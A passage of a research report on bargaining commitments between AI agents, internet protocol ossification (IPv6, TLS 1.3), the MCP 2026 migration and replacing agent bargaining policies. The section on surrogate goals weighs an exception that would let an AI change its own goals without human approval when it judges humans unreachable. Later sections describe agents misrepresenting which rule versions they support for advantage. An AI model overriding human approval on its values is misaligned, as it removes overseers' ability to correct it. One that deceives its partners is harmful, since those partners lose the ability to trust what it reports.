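A change that leaves everyone better off can still fail if each side fears that joining will weaken its bargaining position. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues rules out this failure by assuming that both parties know all the payoffs, commit at the same time, and can read each other's programs. It also assumes that each is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. That assumption is plausible because a renegotiation program treats a partner that doesn't renegotiate exactly as it would have without renegotiation. Finally, the proof assumes that a party that expects the same outcome either way prefers to take part.

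DiGiovanni's agenda lists several gaps in this argument. Agents in the real world may commit one after another, although unpublished work suggests the result might still hold in that case. An agent may also bargain harder with anyone who has a fallback, without looking closely at its partner's program. The published version of the program offers its fallback too freely, so a partner loses little by raising its demands. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but hasn't confirmed it formally.

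The parties also have to verify what the other program would have done in different circumstances, which nobody can do with a language model today. Some safe Pareto improvements require less verification. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use a certain action.

A fallback can also encourage risky commitments, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose that the two AIs in the 60% example expect a clash to lead to a fallback worth 40 to each instead of a conflict worth 10. Without the fallback, locking in 60% was the better choice only if the chance of a clash was below 25%. With it, locking in is better at any chance short of certainty. An AI that puts the chance at 30% would therefore stay flexible without the fallback but lock in with it. If the other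 AI has also locked in 60% but has no fallback program, the two end up in a conflict that the expectation of a fallback helped to cause.

DiGiovanni considers two rules against this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its partner takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have chosen if it had known in advance that the partner wouldn't take part. The AI that moved from flexibility to 60% could satisfy the first rule by demanding 60% from everyone, but it would break the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second rule is necessary.

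Parties may also have to choose among several improvements. In a 2026 study of thousands of randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements available much more often. But it tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can move gains from one side to the other.

### What has to come first

Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. Suppose the restaurant's developer first decides how stubborn its agent will be, knowing that a refused threat will not harm the restaurant. The developer will make the agent refuse almost everything. Once the wholesaler sees this, it has no reason to use the odd threat and may go back to the real one. If the agent already has the surrogate goal when it decides how to bargain, it takes the odd threat seriously and has no reason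 to be reckless.

A developer can lose a safeguard by adding it too late or by adopting a sensible-looking rule that blocks it. DiGiovanni's example is a flat ban on an AI changing its values without human approval. Such a ban makes sense because an AI that rewrites its own goals might drop the ones its developers gave it. But if a war between AIs had killed the people who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

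The exception has its own risk, because the AI would judge whether humans were out of reach. Developers might avoid the problem by installing the safeguard themselves. DiGiovanni observes that it is enough for the agent to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, so developers may not have to change its goals, and a ban on changing goals needn't forbid the safeguard.

For now, the agenda's advice to AI companies is to keep their options open rather than adopt any particular safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but worries that an AI or its developers will make a crude commitment first. The proposed steps take little effort, such as writing a checklist of risky commitments, including good material on the subject in training data, and testing whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. DiGiovanni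 accepts that such measures could have harmful side effects and wants them to target clear mistakes rather than bargaining behaviour in general.

Waiting is risky because a rival may commit first. An AI that stays flexible loses 10 if its rival locks in 60% first, and 39 if the rival locks in 89%. DiGiovanni also raises the possibility that safe Pareto improvements are harder to agree on once one side has moved, in which case delay could prevent them. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought adds that some deals benefit both sides only while both are unsure about the future, as with the delivery rule that developers chose before knowing their customers.

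An agent can protect itself against a greedy first mover by committing to a modest minimum share. If each AI visibly commits to refusing less than 40%, neither gains by demanding more than 60%, and every split between those limits remains possible. Agents should avoid minimums above half, because two agents that each insist on 60%, for example, are guaranteed to conflict. Even low minimums carry some risk, because the other side may already have locked in a higher demand, or the two sides may measure their shares differently, as Kokotajlo's AIs did.

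## Why do widely used internet protocols become hard to change?

Whether developers should set a rule early depends heavily on how hard it will be to change later, and internet engineers have faced this difficulty since the early 1980s. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has published three studies of the problem, RFC 5218, RFC 8170 and RFC 9170, in the series that also contains the internet's standards.

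### How an unused option stops working

Engineers expect protocols to need changes, so they usually include extension points, which are places reserved for later additions that older systems have to tolerate. Many extension points fail when somebody finally uses them. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, attribute this mostly to disuse. When deployed systems assume a protocol's present form, the protocol becomes impossible to change in practice, a process engineers call ossification.

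Suppose every joint salmon order has a field for the number of companies sharing the delivery. The standard allows any number, but for two years only the restaurant and the hotel share orders, so the field always contains 2. A programmer at the wholesaler writes a billing program that charges each company half and tests it on past orders. The program violates the standard, but every bill is correct until a café joins and the field changes to 3. The program then charges all three companies half each. The café's order followed the standard, but billing had worked before the café joined, so the café's developer gets the complaints.

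On the internet, a middlebox often takes the place of the billing program. A middlebox is a device between the two ends of a connection that reads the traffic, such as a firewall or a company's web filter. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that the makers of these devices may not know every protocol in detail, so they often test against the traffic they see. They don't discover a mistake until a new version of the protocol triggers it, and by then customers have installed the device.

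Repairs are slow because somebody has to trace the failure, find out who made the faulty product, agree on a fix, contact the owners and wait for them to install it. Meanwhile, whoever introduced the change has a product that looks less reliable than its competitors. Thomson and Pauly note that even rare failures make developers much less likely to adopt a change. The chance of failure also grows with the number of programs that handle a message. If each program has a 1% chance of rejecting a new value, the message gets past two programs about 98% of the time and past ten only about 90% of the time.

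The harm a failure does matters as much as how often it happens. Multipath TCP, an addition to the internet's main transport protocol, lets one connection use several routes. If a middlebox blocks it, the connection continues as ordinary TCP, so developers could release it without much risk. TCP Fast Open, which saves time by sending data at the start of a connection, needed every device along the path to tolerate it, and failures on very few network paths were enough to stop it.

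Reserving part of a protocol for future use doesn't help much if nobody specifies how it should be handled. In 1981, the designers of the Internet Protocol (IP) set aside an eighth of all addresses without defining their use. Engineers later used half of them for sending one message to many receivers. Nobody has managed to reclaim the other half, about 268 million addresses, even though the internet has since run short of addresses.

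By contrast, Thomson and Pauly find no significant barrier to adding new headers to email, although the design is ordinary. Every email carries a list of headers, such as the sender and the subject, and the protocol can't deliver a message without them. People also invent new headers all the time, so a mail program that can't handle unfamiliar ones fails almost at once, and its developer fixes it.

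### A switch on a set date

*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes two ways to replace a protocol with an incompatible successor. Everybody can switch at once, on a "flag day", or both protocols can run side by side, in "coexistence", until people retire the old one.

The best-known flag day is 1 January 1983, when the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, switched from an older protocol, NCP, to TCP/IP. Postel's (1981) *NCP/TCP transition plan* gave each organisation on the network until January 1982 to start work and about a year to finish. Computers that had only NCP couldn't communicate directly with those that had only TCP, so the plan provided relay computers that ran both.

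Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. He guessed that the network would grow from 200 hosts to 250 during 1982, and warned that his figures were speculative. If the original 200 hosts had split evenly between the two protocols, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. He expected a peak of only 3,825, because most hosts would run both protocols for a while and need no relay.

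The deadline produced a jump in adoption, but many hosts missed it. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, counted the hosts that accepted a remote login over TCP. The count was 95 of 314 on 28 December 1982, 151 of 315 a week later, after the switch, and 190 of 325 by 22 February. They expected 89% at most, because some hosts never offered logins, but seven weeks after the deadline about a third of the hosts they expected were still missing. The network had only a few hundred machines, and the government department that paid for it had already adopted TCP/IP as its standard.

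### Thirty years of IPv6

The IETF published the first specification of IPv6 in December 1995 because IPv4, the version in use, allowed only about 4.3 billion addresses. A device with only an IPv6 address can't exchange data directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. The first transition plan, published within a year, recommended running both versions until every host had IPv6, after which people could retire IPv4.

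In 2017, Thaler described the transition to IPv6 as still in progress, and it remains so. Google's daily measurements show that the share of its users connecting over IPv6 rose from below 1% in mid-2012 to a little under half in late 2025, thirty years after the first specification.

Thaler attributes the delay in adopting IPv6 mainly to incentives. A website gained nothing by adding IPv6 because all its visitors already had IPv4, and internet providers were in the same position. Operating system makers had a reason to add it because it let games and file-sharing programs connect users directly. As a result, many computers could use IPv6 long before their networks offered it.

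Meanwhile, a workaround called network address translation (NAT) spread quickly. It lets a household or company share one IPv4 address, and a single network can install it without anyone else's help. NAT broke some programs, so developers wrote further workarounds. Each one made IPv4 more complicated but also gave people less reason to leave it.

South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it, but Thaler judges that few of these measures were valuable enough to drive much adoption. IPv6 use grew significantly only some years after regional registries ran out of IPv4 addresses. Some early advocates had predicted that the addresses would run out years sooner than they did, and the exaggeration damaged the protocol's credibility.

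Coordinated events worked better because they removed the penalty for going first, though they didn't make IPv6 itself more attractive. A website that turned on IPv6 alone risked losing visitors with faulty IPv6 connections to a competitor that hadn't. On World IPv6 Day in June 2011, competing companies turned it on together, planning to turn it off after a day. Some found no problems and left it on. A year later, at World IPv6 Launch, websites turned it on permanently and large internet providers promised it to at least 1% of their users.

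### How TLS 1.3 had to imitate TLS 1.2

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In principle it is much easier to replace than IPv4, because a browser and a server that both support a new version can use it even if no one else does. In the original design, the browser's first message gives the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version they share. A server that doesn't support the browser's newest version should reply with an older one.

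Some servers closed the connection when a browser offered a newer version of TLS than they supported. When browsers added TLS 1.2, most of them responded to these failures by retrying with older versions, which let attackers force a connection back to an insecure one. Most of the faulty sites eventually repaired their servers, so Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016. The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that the problem was over, but internet scans found that more than 3% of servers still failed when a browser offered the new version.

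The designers then left the old version field permanently at the number for TLS 1.2 and put the real list of versions in an extension. Most servers that didn't understand the extension correctly ignored it. In a January 2017 update to *TLS version intolerance in SSL Pulse*, Ristic (2016) predicted that TLS 1.3 would spread largely without compatibility problems. The next month, Chrome and Firefox turned it on for some of their users, and connections failed far more often than expected. For some people, TLS 1.3 failed on every website.

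The cause was middleboxes. TLS 1.3 had dropped a few fields that were in every earlier version and no longer did anything useful, and some devices blocked connections without them. Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested making the new protocol look like the old one, so engineers put the useless fields back. The table shows how often connections failed:

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 as designed | TLS 1.3 disguised as TLS 1.2 |
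|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | – |
| Chrome, late 2017 | 1.4% | – | 1.2% |
| Firefox to Gmail, late 2017 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The last row comes from the most careful of these tests. In *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, Rescorla (2017) reports that about 160,000 copies of Firefox each tried every version five times, in random order, and counted a version as failing only if all five attempts failed. The difference between TLS 1.2 and the disguised version was no larger than chance would produce. The size of the original problem is less certain because the testers used different methods and groups of users. According to *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, the extra failures ranged from almost none at Facebook to about 1.5% for Firefox and 3.4% for Chrome.

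The IETF's November 2017 meeting reached strong consensus for the changes (Salz, 2017, *IETF 100*). Several devices still broke when Google turned on the disguised version for most Chrome users that December (Benjamin, 2017, *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*). Some Canon printers failed because their security library used the number 40 for an experimental feature, and TLS 1.3 had given the same number to an essential one. Canon planned an update, but Benjamin noted that few people update their printers. The designers changed the number in the next draft.

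The IETF published the finished TLS 1.3 standard in August 2018, nearly two years after Cloudflare began supporting drafts of it on its servers. A browser using TLS 1.3 still begins every connection with the version number of TLS 1.2.

### What keeps a protocol changeable

Version negotiation is meant to make protocols easier to change, but on its own it has a poor record. It gets no real testing until a second version exists, and by then faulty code is in wide use. IP packets have a version number in their first four bits, but equipment on local networks treated every IP packet as version 4. Engineers therefore gave IPv6 a separate label in the outer wrapper that local networks put around each packet, which worked because the wrapper already carried many different labels. Very simple rules have done better. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network devices, required devices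 to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number. Devices followed this rule, and later versions caused little trouble.

GREASE, which David Benjamin proposed for TLS, simulates regular use of a protocol's extension points. A browser adds meaningless values, chosen at random from a reserved set, to the lists of options it sends. A correct server ignores them, while a faulty one fails immediately, when its developer can still fix it easily. GREASE works only where one side offers a list. Under the old TLS scheme, a browser named only the highest version it supported, so naming a made-up one would also have claimed support for every version below it, including real ones the browser didn't support.

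Thomson and Pauly say that GREASE has exposed faults in some TLS software but that its wider value is unproven. Sullivan points out that it targets servers, so middleboxes can still ossify, and it missed the Canon printers because they failed on one particular number. It also can't test a value that has consequences. In the salmon example, agents could put a random extra field in every order to check that the wholesaler's software ignores it, but the billing error would surface only if three companies actually shared a delivery now and then.

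Encryption stops middleboxes from making a protocol hard to change, because they can't depend on details they can't read. QUIC, a transport protocol the IETF standardised in 2021, encrypts most of the control information that TCP sends in the open. Google's engineers had seen the need for this in 2016, when they changed a single unencrypted bit in an early version of QUIC and one type of firewall began dropping users' packets. A separate document lists the few properties that will stay the same in every version. In 2023, the IETF published a second version with only trivial differences, largely to give developers practice in handling more than one.

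Encryption doesn't fix the software at either end of a connection, which Thomson and Pauly say causes most of these faults. Some network operators also deliberately block any traffic they can't inspect, and changing the protocol's design can't stop them.

Sunset dates work when somebody can enforce them. American television stations stopped analogue broadcasts on 12 June 2009 because a federal regulation required it. Browser makers removed SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS, soon after researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. This broke only a few websites because hardly anyone still depended on it. Sullivan estimated in 2017 that removing TLS 1.0 the same way would have cut off around 10% of users. Thaler thinks nobody can impose a timeline on an uncoordinated transition at the scale of the internet, and no IPv4 sunset date has gained wide acceptance.

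Software makers and operators can also set a deadline for removing a workaround. The domain name system (DNS), which turns web addresses into numerical ones, has an extension mechanism that some servers handled wrongly. Other DNS software retried without it, so the owners of the faulty servers never noticed. In 2019, major DNS software makers and operators removed this workaround together on an announced date. The mechanism became reliable, but the change took an enormous coordination effort, and a few websites became unreachable for most users until their owners fixed the problem.

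The slowest remedy, adding support gradually, is also the least disruptive. Explicit Congestion Notification lets routers warn computers about congestion before data is lost. When people first tried it in the early 2000s, some home routers crashed, and firewalls began blocking it. Windows and Linux servers later began accepting it when a client requested it, without requesting it themselves, which put nobody's connection at risk. Server support among the million most popular websites rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014, by which time requesting it had become much safer.

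### What makes a migration expensive

The three migrations differ on the features that the IETF documents treat as most important:

| | NCP to TCP/IP | IPv4 to IPv6 | TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | A few hundred hosts with one sponsor | Most networks, websites and device makers | Browser and server developers |
| Could devices in between block it? | Hardly | Yes | Yes, and nobody knew which |
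| Did the first to move benefit? | Little | Hardly | Yes, with any partner that had it |
| Could old and new work together? | Through relays | Through translators | Yes, once disguised |
| Duration | 14 months from plan to deadline | Over 30 years, unfinished | About four years from first draft to standard |

The TCP/IP switch had neither backward compatibility nor much benefit for early movers, so a small network with a powerful sponsor can evidently change protocols without either. IPv6 also lacked both, but on a network that nobody controlled. TLS 1.3 had both, and its trouble came almost entirely from intermediaries. Three cases can't show how much each feature contributes, but the pattern agrees with a wider set of cases. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) found that a protocol's early success depends mostly on meeting a real need and benefiting its first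 users before others join.

They also found that technical quality had little influence on early success. IPv4 beat IPX, which was arguably better designed at first, largely because anyone could get free IPv4 code. Quality matters more later, when a successful protocol has outgrown its original purpose and so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. If cooperation standards for AI agents spread the same way, the one that wins may be the one with the best free software, and its flaws will show up after it is widely adopted.

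### How far this applies to AI agents

Delays like the one TLS 1.3 suffered may be shorter for AI agents, at least where agents deal directly with one another. A company that runs its agents on its own servers can update all of them in an afternoon, unlike a printer, which its owner may never update. An agent that can write code may also be able to read a revised standard and adapt to it without waiting for its developer. If a handful of companies supply most of the agents, they could set dates for ending support for old versions, as browser makers do. But many of the agents' messages will also pass through ordinary software, such as security filters and a wholesaler's twenty-year-old order system, which will become outdated like any other middlebox.

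Adaptable agents may also hide faults. A server that rejects TLS 1.3 produces an error that somebody can count. A language model may guess the meaning of an unfamiliar field and carry on, so the companies would learn of a mistake from a wrong bill. Thaler warns that software can often translate between protocols when their formats differ, but almost never when their meanings differ. Models might even ossify through training. A model that has seen thousands of orders with a 2 in the sharing field could learn to ignore the field, much as the wholesaler's programmer did. Developers could guard against this by varying such values in training, which would be a form of GREASE.

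Faster updates wouldn't have helped IPv6 much, because many computers supported it for years while their networks had no reason to offer it. Bargaining rules add a difficulty that most internet protocols don't have, because people who benefit from the current rule may resist changing it. Thomson and Pauly mostly describe mistakes and neglect, and their remedies generally assume that nobody is trying to prevent the change. If the current delivery rule always gives restaurants their Monday delivery, their agents could learn a fairer rule in minutes, but the agents' developers would still have a reason not to turn it on.

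## Can agent protocols be replaced once agents depend on them?

The best test so far is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data. The restaurant's purchasing agent might use it to check how much salmon is left in the cold store. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a version without the opening step that earlier versions had required for every connection. The official toolkits for building MCP software had close to half a billion downloads a month at the time, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same toolkit repeatedly, but plenty of software depended on the old version.

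This transition has gone much more smoothly than the move to IPv6. But it only changed the format of messages, and bargaining policies would be harder to replace.

### Five versions in twenty months

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The maintainers have released five versions:

| Version | Main change |
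|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release |
| March 2025 | A new way to connect over the web, and messages that carry several requests at once |
| June 2025 | No more messages carrying several requests |
| November 2025 | Experimental support for long-running jobs |
| July 2026 | No more opening handshake or sessions |

The handshake and sessions suited MCP's original purpose. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers had in mind a single application communicating with a program on the same computer. The two sides opened a connection, exchanged information about their capabilities, and kept it until the connection closed.

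Sessions in the old version of MCP caused trouble once companies ran many copies of the same server. Suppose a wholesaler publishes its price list through MCP on three identical servers. When a restaurant's agent connects to the first server, it receives a session number. Every later request then has to go to that server, even if it is overloaded and the others are idle, unless the wholesaler sets up storage that all three share. In the new version, each request includes the protocol version and what the agent can do, so any of the servers can answer it. If the agent is filling a basket, the server gives the basket a number, and the agent includes that number in later requests.

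### How the maintainers managed the change

The maintainers froze a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and published the final version on 28 July. An earlier Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement describes the ten weeks between as time for developers to test the changes on real work. Trial versions of the four main toolkits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, came out about four weeks before the final release, and all four toolkits supported the new version on release day.

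The release also came with a policy for retiring features. Previously, the maintainers had dropped support for messages with several requests one version after adding it, without warning, and had called an older connection method "deprecated" without saying when they would remove it. Large companies using MCP, by contrast, complained that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". Under the new policy (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it as deprecated, or at least ninety days if it poses an active security risk that nobody can fix in place. After that, it stays until the maintainers decide to remove it.

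The Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated three core features in July. Roots let an agent's software identify relevant folders for a server, Sampling let a server request text from the agent's language model, and Logging sent diagnostic messages. The maintainers cannot remove any of them before 28 July 2027. A server that relied on Sampling will have to call a model directly, at its owner's expense.

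The twelve-month rule didn't protect the most important feature, since the maintainers removed the handshake and sessions from the new version immediately. They acknowledged that the release contained breaking changes and wrote, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." The policy's drafters also point out that if a toolkit supports only the latest version, a developer who rarely updates it could miss the warning by going from a version that predates it to one released after the removal.

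### What migration cost users

The specification broke compatibility, but the toolkits restored most of it. A client is the agent's side of an MCP connection. One built with a new toolkit first tries the new method and falls back to the old handshake if the server doesn't recognise it. Servers built with the new toolkits can answer both kinds of client:

| | Old server | Server supporting both | Server supporting only the new version |
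|---|---|---|---|
| **Old client** | Works | Works | Refused |
| **New client** | Works, using the handshake | Works | Works |

Nothing stopped working on 28 July. In its guidance, Model Context Protocol (2026) promised to keep fixing the old TypeScript toolkit for at least six months after its successor came out, and companies could move when they liked.

Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, converted one of his old servers and ended up with much less code, because the server no longer had to create, look up and delete sessions. But a server whose old clients still need real sessions has to run the original code alongside the new code.

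Some of the migration work came from dependencies that nobody had documented. In *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, Tiwari (2026), who sells tools for testing MCP software, describes servers that kept a basket or an open file in the session, so their owners had to find each case and give it an explicit number. The error code for a missing resource also changed, and programs that check for the old code no longer detect the error. The new version puts the name of the requested operation in a header, so a network device that strips out unfamiliar headers breaks the connection. *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), by consultants at noze, adds that companies have to rewrite any gateway that sorts traffic by session number.

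Four months after the release, the complaint Tiwari hears most is that some clients can't connect after people migrate. Those clients run inside agents with fixed software versions, internal tools that nobody maintains, and desktop programs whose users never update. Tiwari advises server owners to count requests from old clients and announce a cut-off date only after the number has stayed near zero for a few weeks. Nobody knows how close MCP as a whole is to that point because, as the policy's drafters noted, the project has no shared usage data.

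### Why it was feasible

Most MCP developers rely on a toolkit to write the protocol's messages, so four toolkit teams could do most of the work of a version change for everyone. The project requires its main toolkits to support each new version on time to keep their status. The move to IPv6, by contrast, needed separate decisions from thousands of networks and websites.

MCP also has one steward, and its core maintainers could set a date for a change and settle disputes. The protocol was less than two years old, so most users still knew how their software worked.

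Upgrading helped a company immediately, even if its partners hadn't upgraded. The wholesaler could drop its shared memory as soon as it installed the new toolkit, which also handles most old clients without sessions. Staff at AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly praised the release. Their statements are promotional, but the companies had little to disagree about, because no company earns more by having session numbers. Sampling is a partial exception, since removing it moves a cost from one side to the other.

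### Where the wider effort stands

MCP is now one of several agent standards hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. OpenAI (2025) warned that without common conventions and neutral governance, agents might split into "incompatible silos". A2A, the protocol for exchanges between agents, joined in August 2026 and has the backing of more than 150 organisations, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). By late October, the foundation hosted ten projects, as EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports.

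The US government is leaving industry to write the standards. NIST, its standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three parts: supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and advancing research on agent security and identity. The initiative does not require companies to adopt any particular protocol.

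New protocols keep appearing. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, lead the Personal Agent Protocol, which lets a company state what a customer's own agent may do. In an example from Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, any agent may search a hotel's rooms, but it can see reservations only after the customer signs in and can book only with the customer's approval. In poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), people who track the protocol write that a rival called PACT launched on the same day to solve the same problem, and that they expect some of these protocols to merge or fade.

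The Personal Agent Protocol has already had a small version of MCP's problem. Version 1.0 is incompatible with version 0.4. A post on a Korean developer forum, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), reports that on 17 November three Shopify shops and the website of a company called Mercury still published 0.4 files, which agents that support only 1.0 can't use.

Observers disagree about how much effort competing agent protocols waste. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, calls the competition "a land grab in progress". Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, writes that new groups seem to appear almost weekly, but found less direct duplication than one might expect between the W3C and the IETF, which write most web and internet standards. Both sources discuss protocols for purposes such as identity, discovery and payment. Competition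 among these protocols is a nuisance, but a developer can support several at once.

### Why bargaining policies are harder to replace

Suppose every purchasing agent runs a bargaining program that cooperates only with its own version, much as Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only with exact copies. Two agents with the old version get a payoff of 3 each. The developers then write a better version, and two agents that both have it get 4 each. If an agent with the old version meets one with the new version, both defect and each gets 1.

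Let x be the share of agents that have moved to the new version, and suppose that agents meet at random. An agent that moves gets 4 from a share x of its partners and 1 from the rest, or 1 + 3x on average. An agent that stays gets 3 from partners that haven't moved and 1 from those that have, or 3 − 2x on average. Moving is better only if 1 + 3x is greater than 3 − 2x, so x must be above 0.4. If nobody has moved, the first agent to move drops from 3 to 1, so nobody moves, although everyone would gain if they all did.

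More generally, let c be the payoff when both have the old version, d the payoff from mutual defection, and g the extra gain from the new version. Moving pays d + (c + g − d)x and staying pays c − (c − d)x, so the threshold is

x = (c − d) / (2(c − d) + g)

| Old version (c) | Mutual defection (d) | Gain from upgrading (g) | Share that must move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
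| 3 | 1 | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | −9 | 1 | 48% |

The threshold is always below half because the new version is better, but it falls slowly as the new version's payoff rises. For 10% of agents to start a general move, that payoff has to be 19, more than six times the old version's. The last row shows that replacement is harder where a breakdown does more damage. Unfortunately, the developers most worried about catastrophic conflict between their systems would also find it hardest to correct an early mistake.

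Crossing the threshold also lowers payoffs. When exactly 40% of agents have moved, every agent averages 2.2, and the overall average doesn't return to 3 until 80% have moved. A group of developers that upgrades together benefits immediately only if it supplies more than two thirds of the agents, because 1 + 3x has to exceed 3. A smaller group can still succeed if it supplies more than 40%, but its agents average less than 3 until enough others follow.

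These figures assume that agents meet at random. If the city's fish traders do 70% of their business with one another, they can all upgrade at once and average 3.1, whatever everyone else does. Developers could therefore replace a bargaining policy one group of traders at a time, starting with the groups that deal least with outsiders.

### Agents that support both versions

MCP avoided this barrier because new clients also support the old version. A bargaining program could do the same by cooperating under the new rules with partners that have them and under the old rules with everyone else. If old agents cooperate with it, it gets 3 from each of them and 4 from each upgraded agent, for an average of 3 + x, where x is the share of agents that have upgraded. That is at least as good as keeping only the old rules, so even the first developer to upgrade loses nothing.

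That works only if the old version was written to accept such a program. An old MCP server responds to the message it receives, whether or not the client also knows a newer protocol. But a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself checks its partner's text. The upgraded program's text is different, so the old one defects, and the threshold stays at 40%. Support for newer versions can't be added later, because changing the old program would itself be an upgrade that other old programs reject.

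Developers could plan for replacement in the first version. It might cooperate with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it, as FairBot does, but nobody can prove this about a language model. It might instead accept any version signed by a steward the developers agree on. The steward could then approve a version that exploits the others, so developers would have to trust the steward far more than MCP's users have to trust the MCP maintainers.

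Supporting both versions also doesn't help when the new one is worse for some of its users. Suppose the old rule puts every joint order on Monday, as the restaurant prefers, and the proposed rule alternates between Monday and Thursday. The change lowers the restaurant's average from 3 to 2.5, so its developer has no reason to install the new rule. Even if the developer does install it, the restaurant's agent gains by claiming to know only the old one, much as attackers gained by forcing browsers back to an older version of TLS. The MCP maintainers never had to deal with this, because a client gains nothing by pretending to be out of date.

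### Rules with an expiry date

Developers could write an end date into the first version, so that the old programs stop cooperating with one another after, say, 31 December. From then on, an agent that stays on the old version gets 1 from every partner, and an agent that moves to the new one gets 1 + 3x. Moving is better as soon as anyone else has moved, so the 40% barrier disappears. If everyone upgrades on the same day, they also avoid the period of lower payoffs when some agents have moved and others haven't.

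An end date also weakens the bargaining position of whoever benefits from the old rule. Once the Monday rule lapses, the restaurant has to reach a new agreement with the hotel or lose the discount. Companies that expect to benefit from a rule would therefore resist an expiry clause, so developers would find it easier to include one before anyone knows who will be selling agents to the restaurants.

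If the date arrives before a replacement does, everyone drops from 3 to 1. MCP's policy guards against this. Its maintainers can't deprecate a feature while its named replacement is still a draft, and they must check that the replacement is still in force before removing the feature. A feature can stay deprecated for much longer than the twelve-month minimum.

Agents also have less reason to follow a rule they know will expire. Suppose two agents each get 3 points a week while both follow the old rule. If one breaks it, that agent gets 5 that week, but its partner then refuses to cooperate again and both get 1 every week afterwards. Breaking the rule gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later week. In the last week before the rule expires, there are no later weeks to lose points in, so both agents break it. Both can foresee this, so following the rule the week before no longer secures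 future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the first. Real agents may not reason that far ahead, but they have more reason to cheat as the expiry date approaches.

An uncertain end avoids the unravelling. If agents expect the rule to last at least one more week on average, they lose at least as much in the future as they gain by cheating. This requires the rule to have at least a 50% chance of surviving each week. Under MCP's approach, maintainers decide when to remove a feature after a minimum period, so the end is uncertain, unlike with a fixed date.

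How much an expiry date weakens cooperation depends on why agents follow the rule. A rule about which day to order on needs no threat of punishment, because an agent that breaks it alone loses the discount even in the final week. Cooperation between programs that read each other's code is also safe, because each reacts to the other within the same deal and neither can cheat by surprise. The most vulnerable rules are those that agents follow to protect future business, such as not lying about the cold store. An expiry date can also weaken cooperation by discouraging companies from spending money to adapt to the rule. A hotel is unlikely to buy a bigger refrigerator for Monday deliveries if the Monday rule has six months left.

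Developers could tie the switch to how many agents are ready instead of to a fixed date. Each agent would install the new version but keep using the old one until, say, 75% of agents had installed it, when those agents would all switch. Nobody would lose anything while waiting, and at 75% the agents that switched would average 3.25 while those left behind would average 1.5. The old version would have to tolerate partners that had installed the new one but weren't using it yet. Developers would also need a count that everyone trusted, which would be hard to produce if some of them gained by delaying the switch.

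## Can rules be written down after customs have formed?

Replacing a bargaining rule is expensive, so developers have a reason to see which rule works in practice before they write one. Codification means turning an existing custom into an explicit, often binding, rule. Suppose that after a year of joint salmon orders, a trade association reads the order logs and notices that most agents in the city give notice before they cancel. Some give a day's notice and others give twelve hours, so the association sets the standard at one day. It also decides who pays the van driver after a late cancellation, which the agents never settled. The published text then gains force as companies copy it into contracts, courts apply it or a legislature adopts it.

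### Merchant custom

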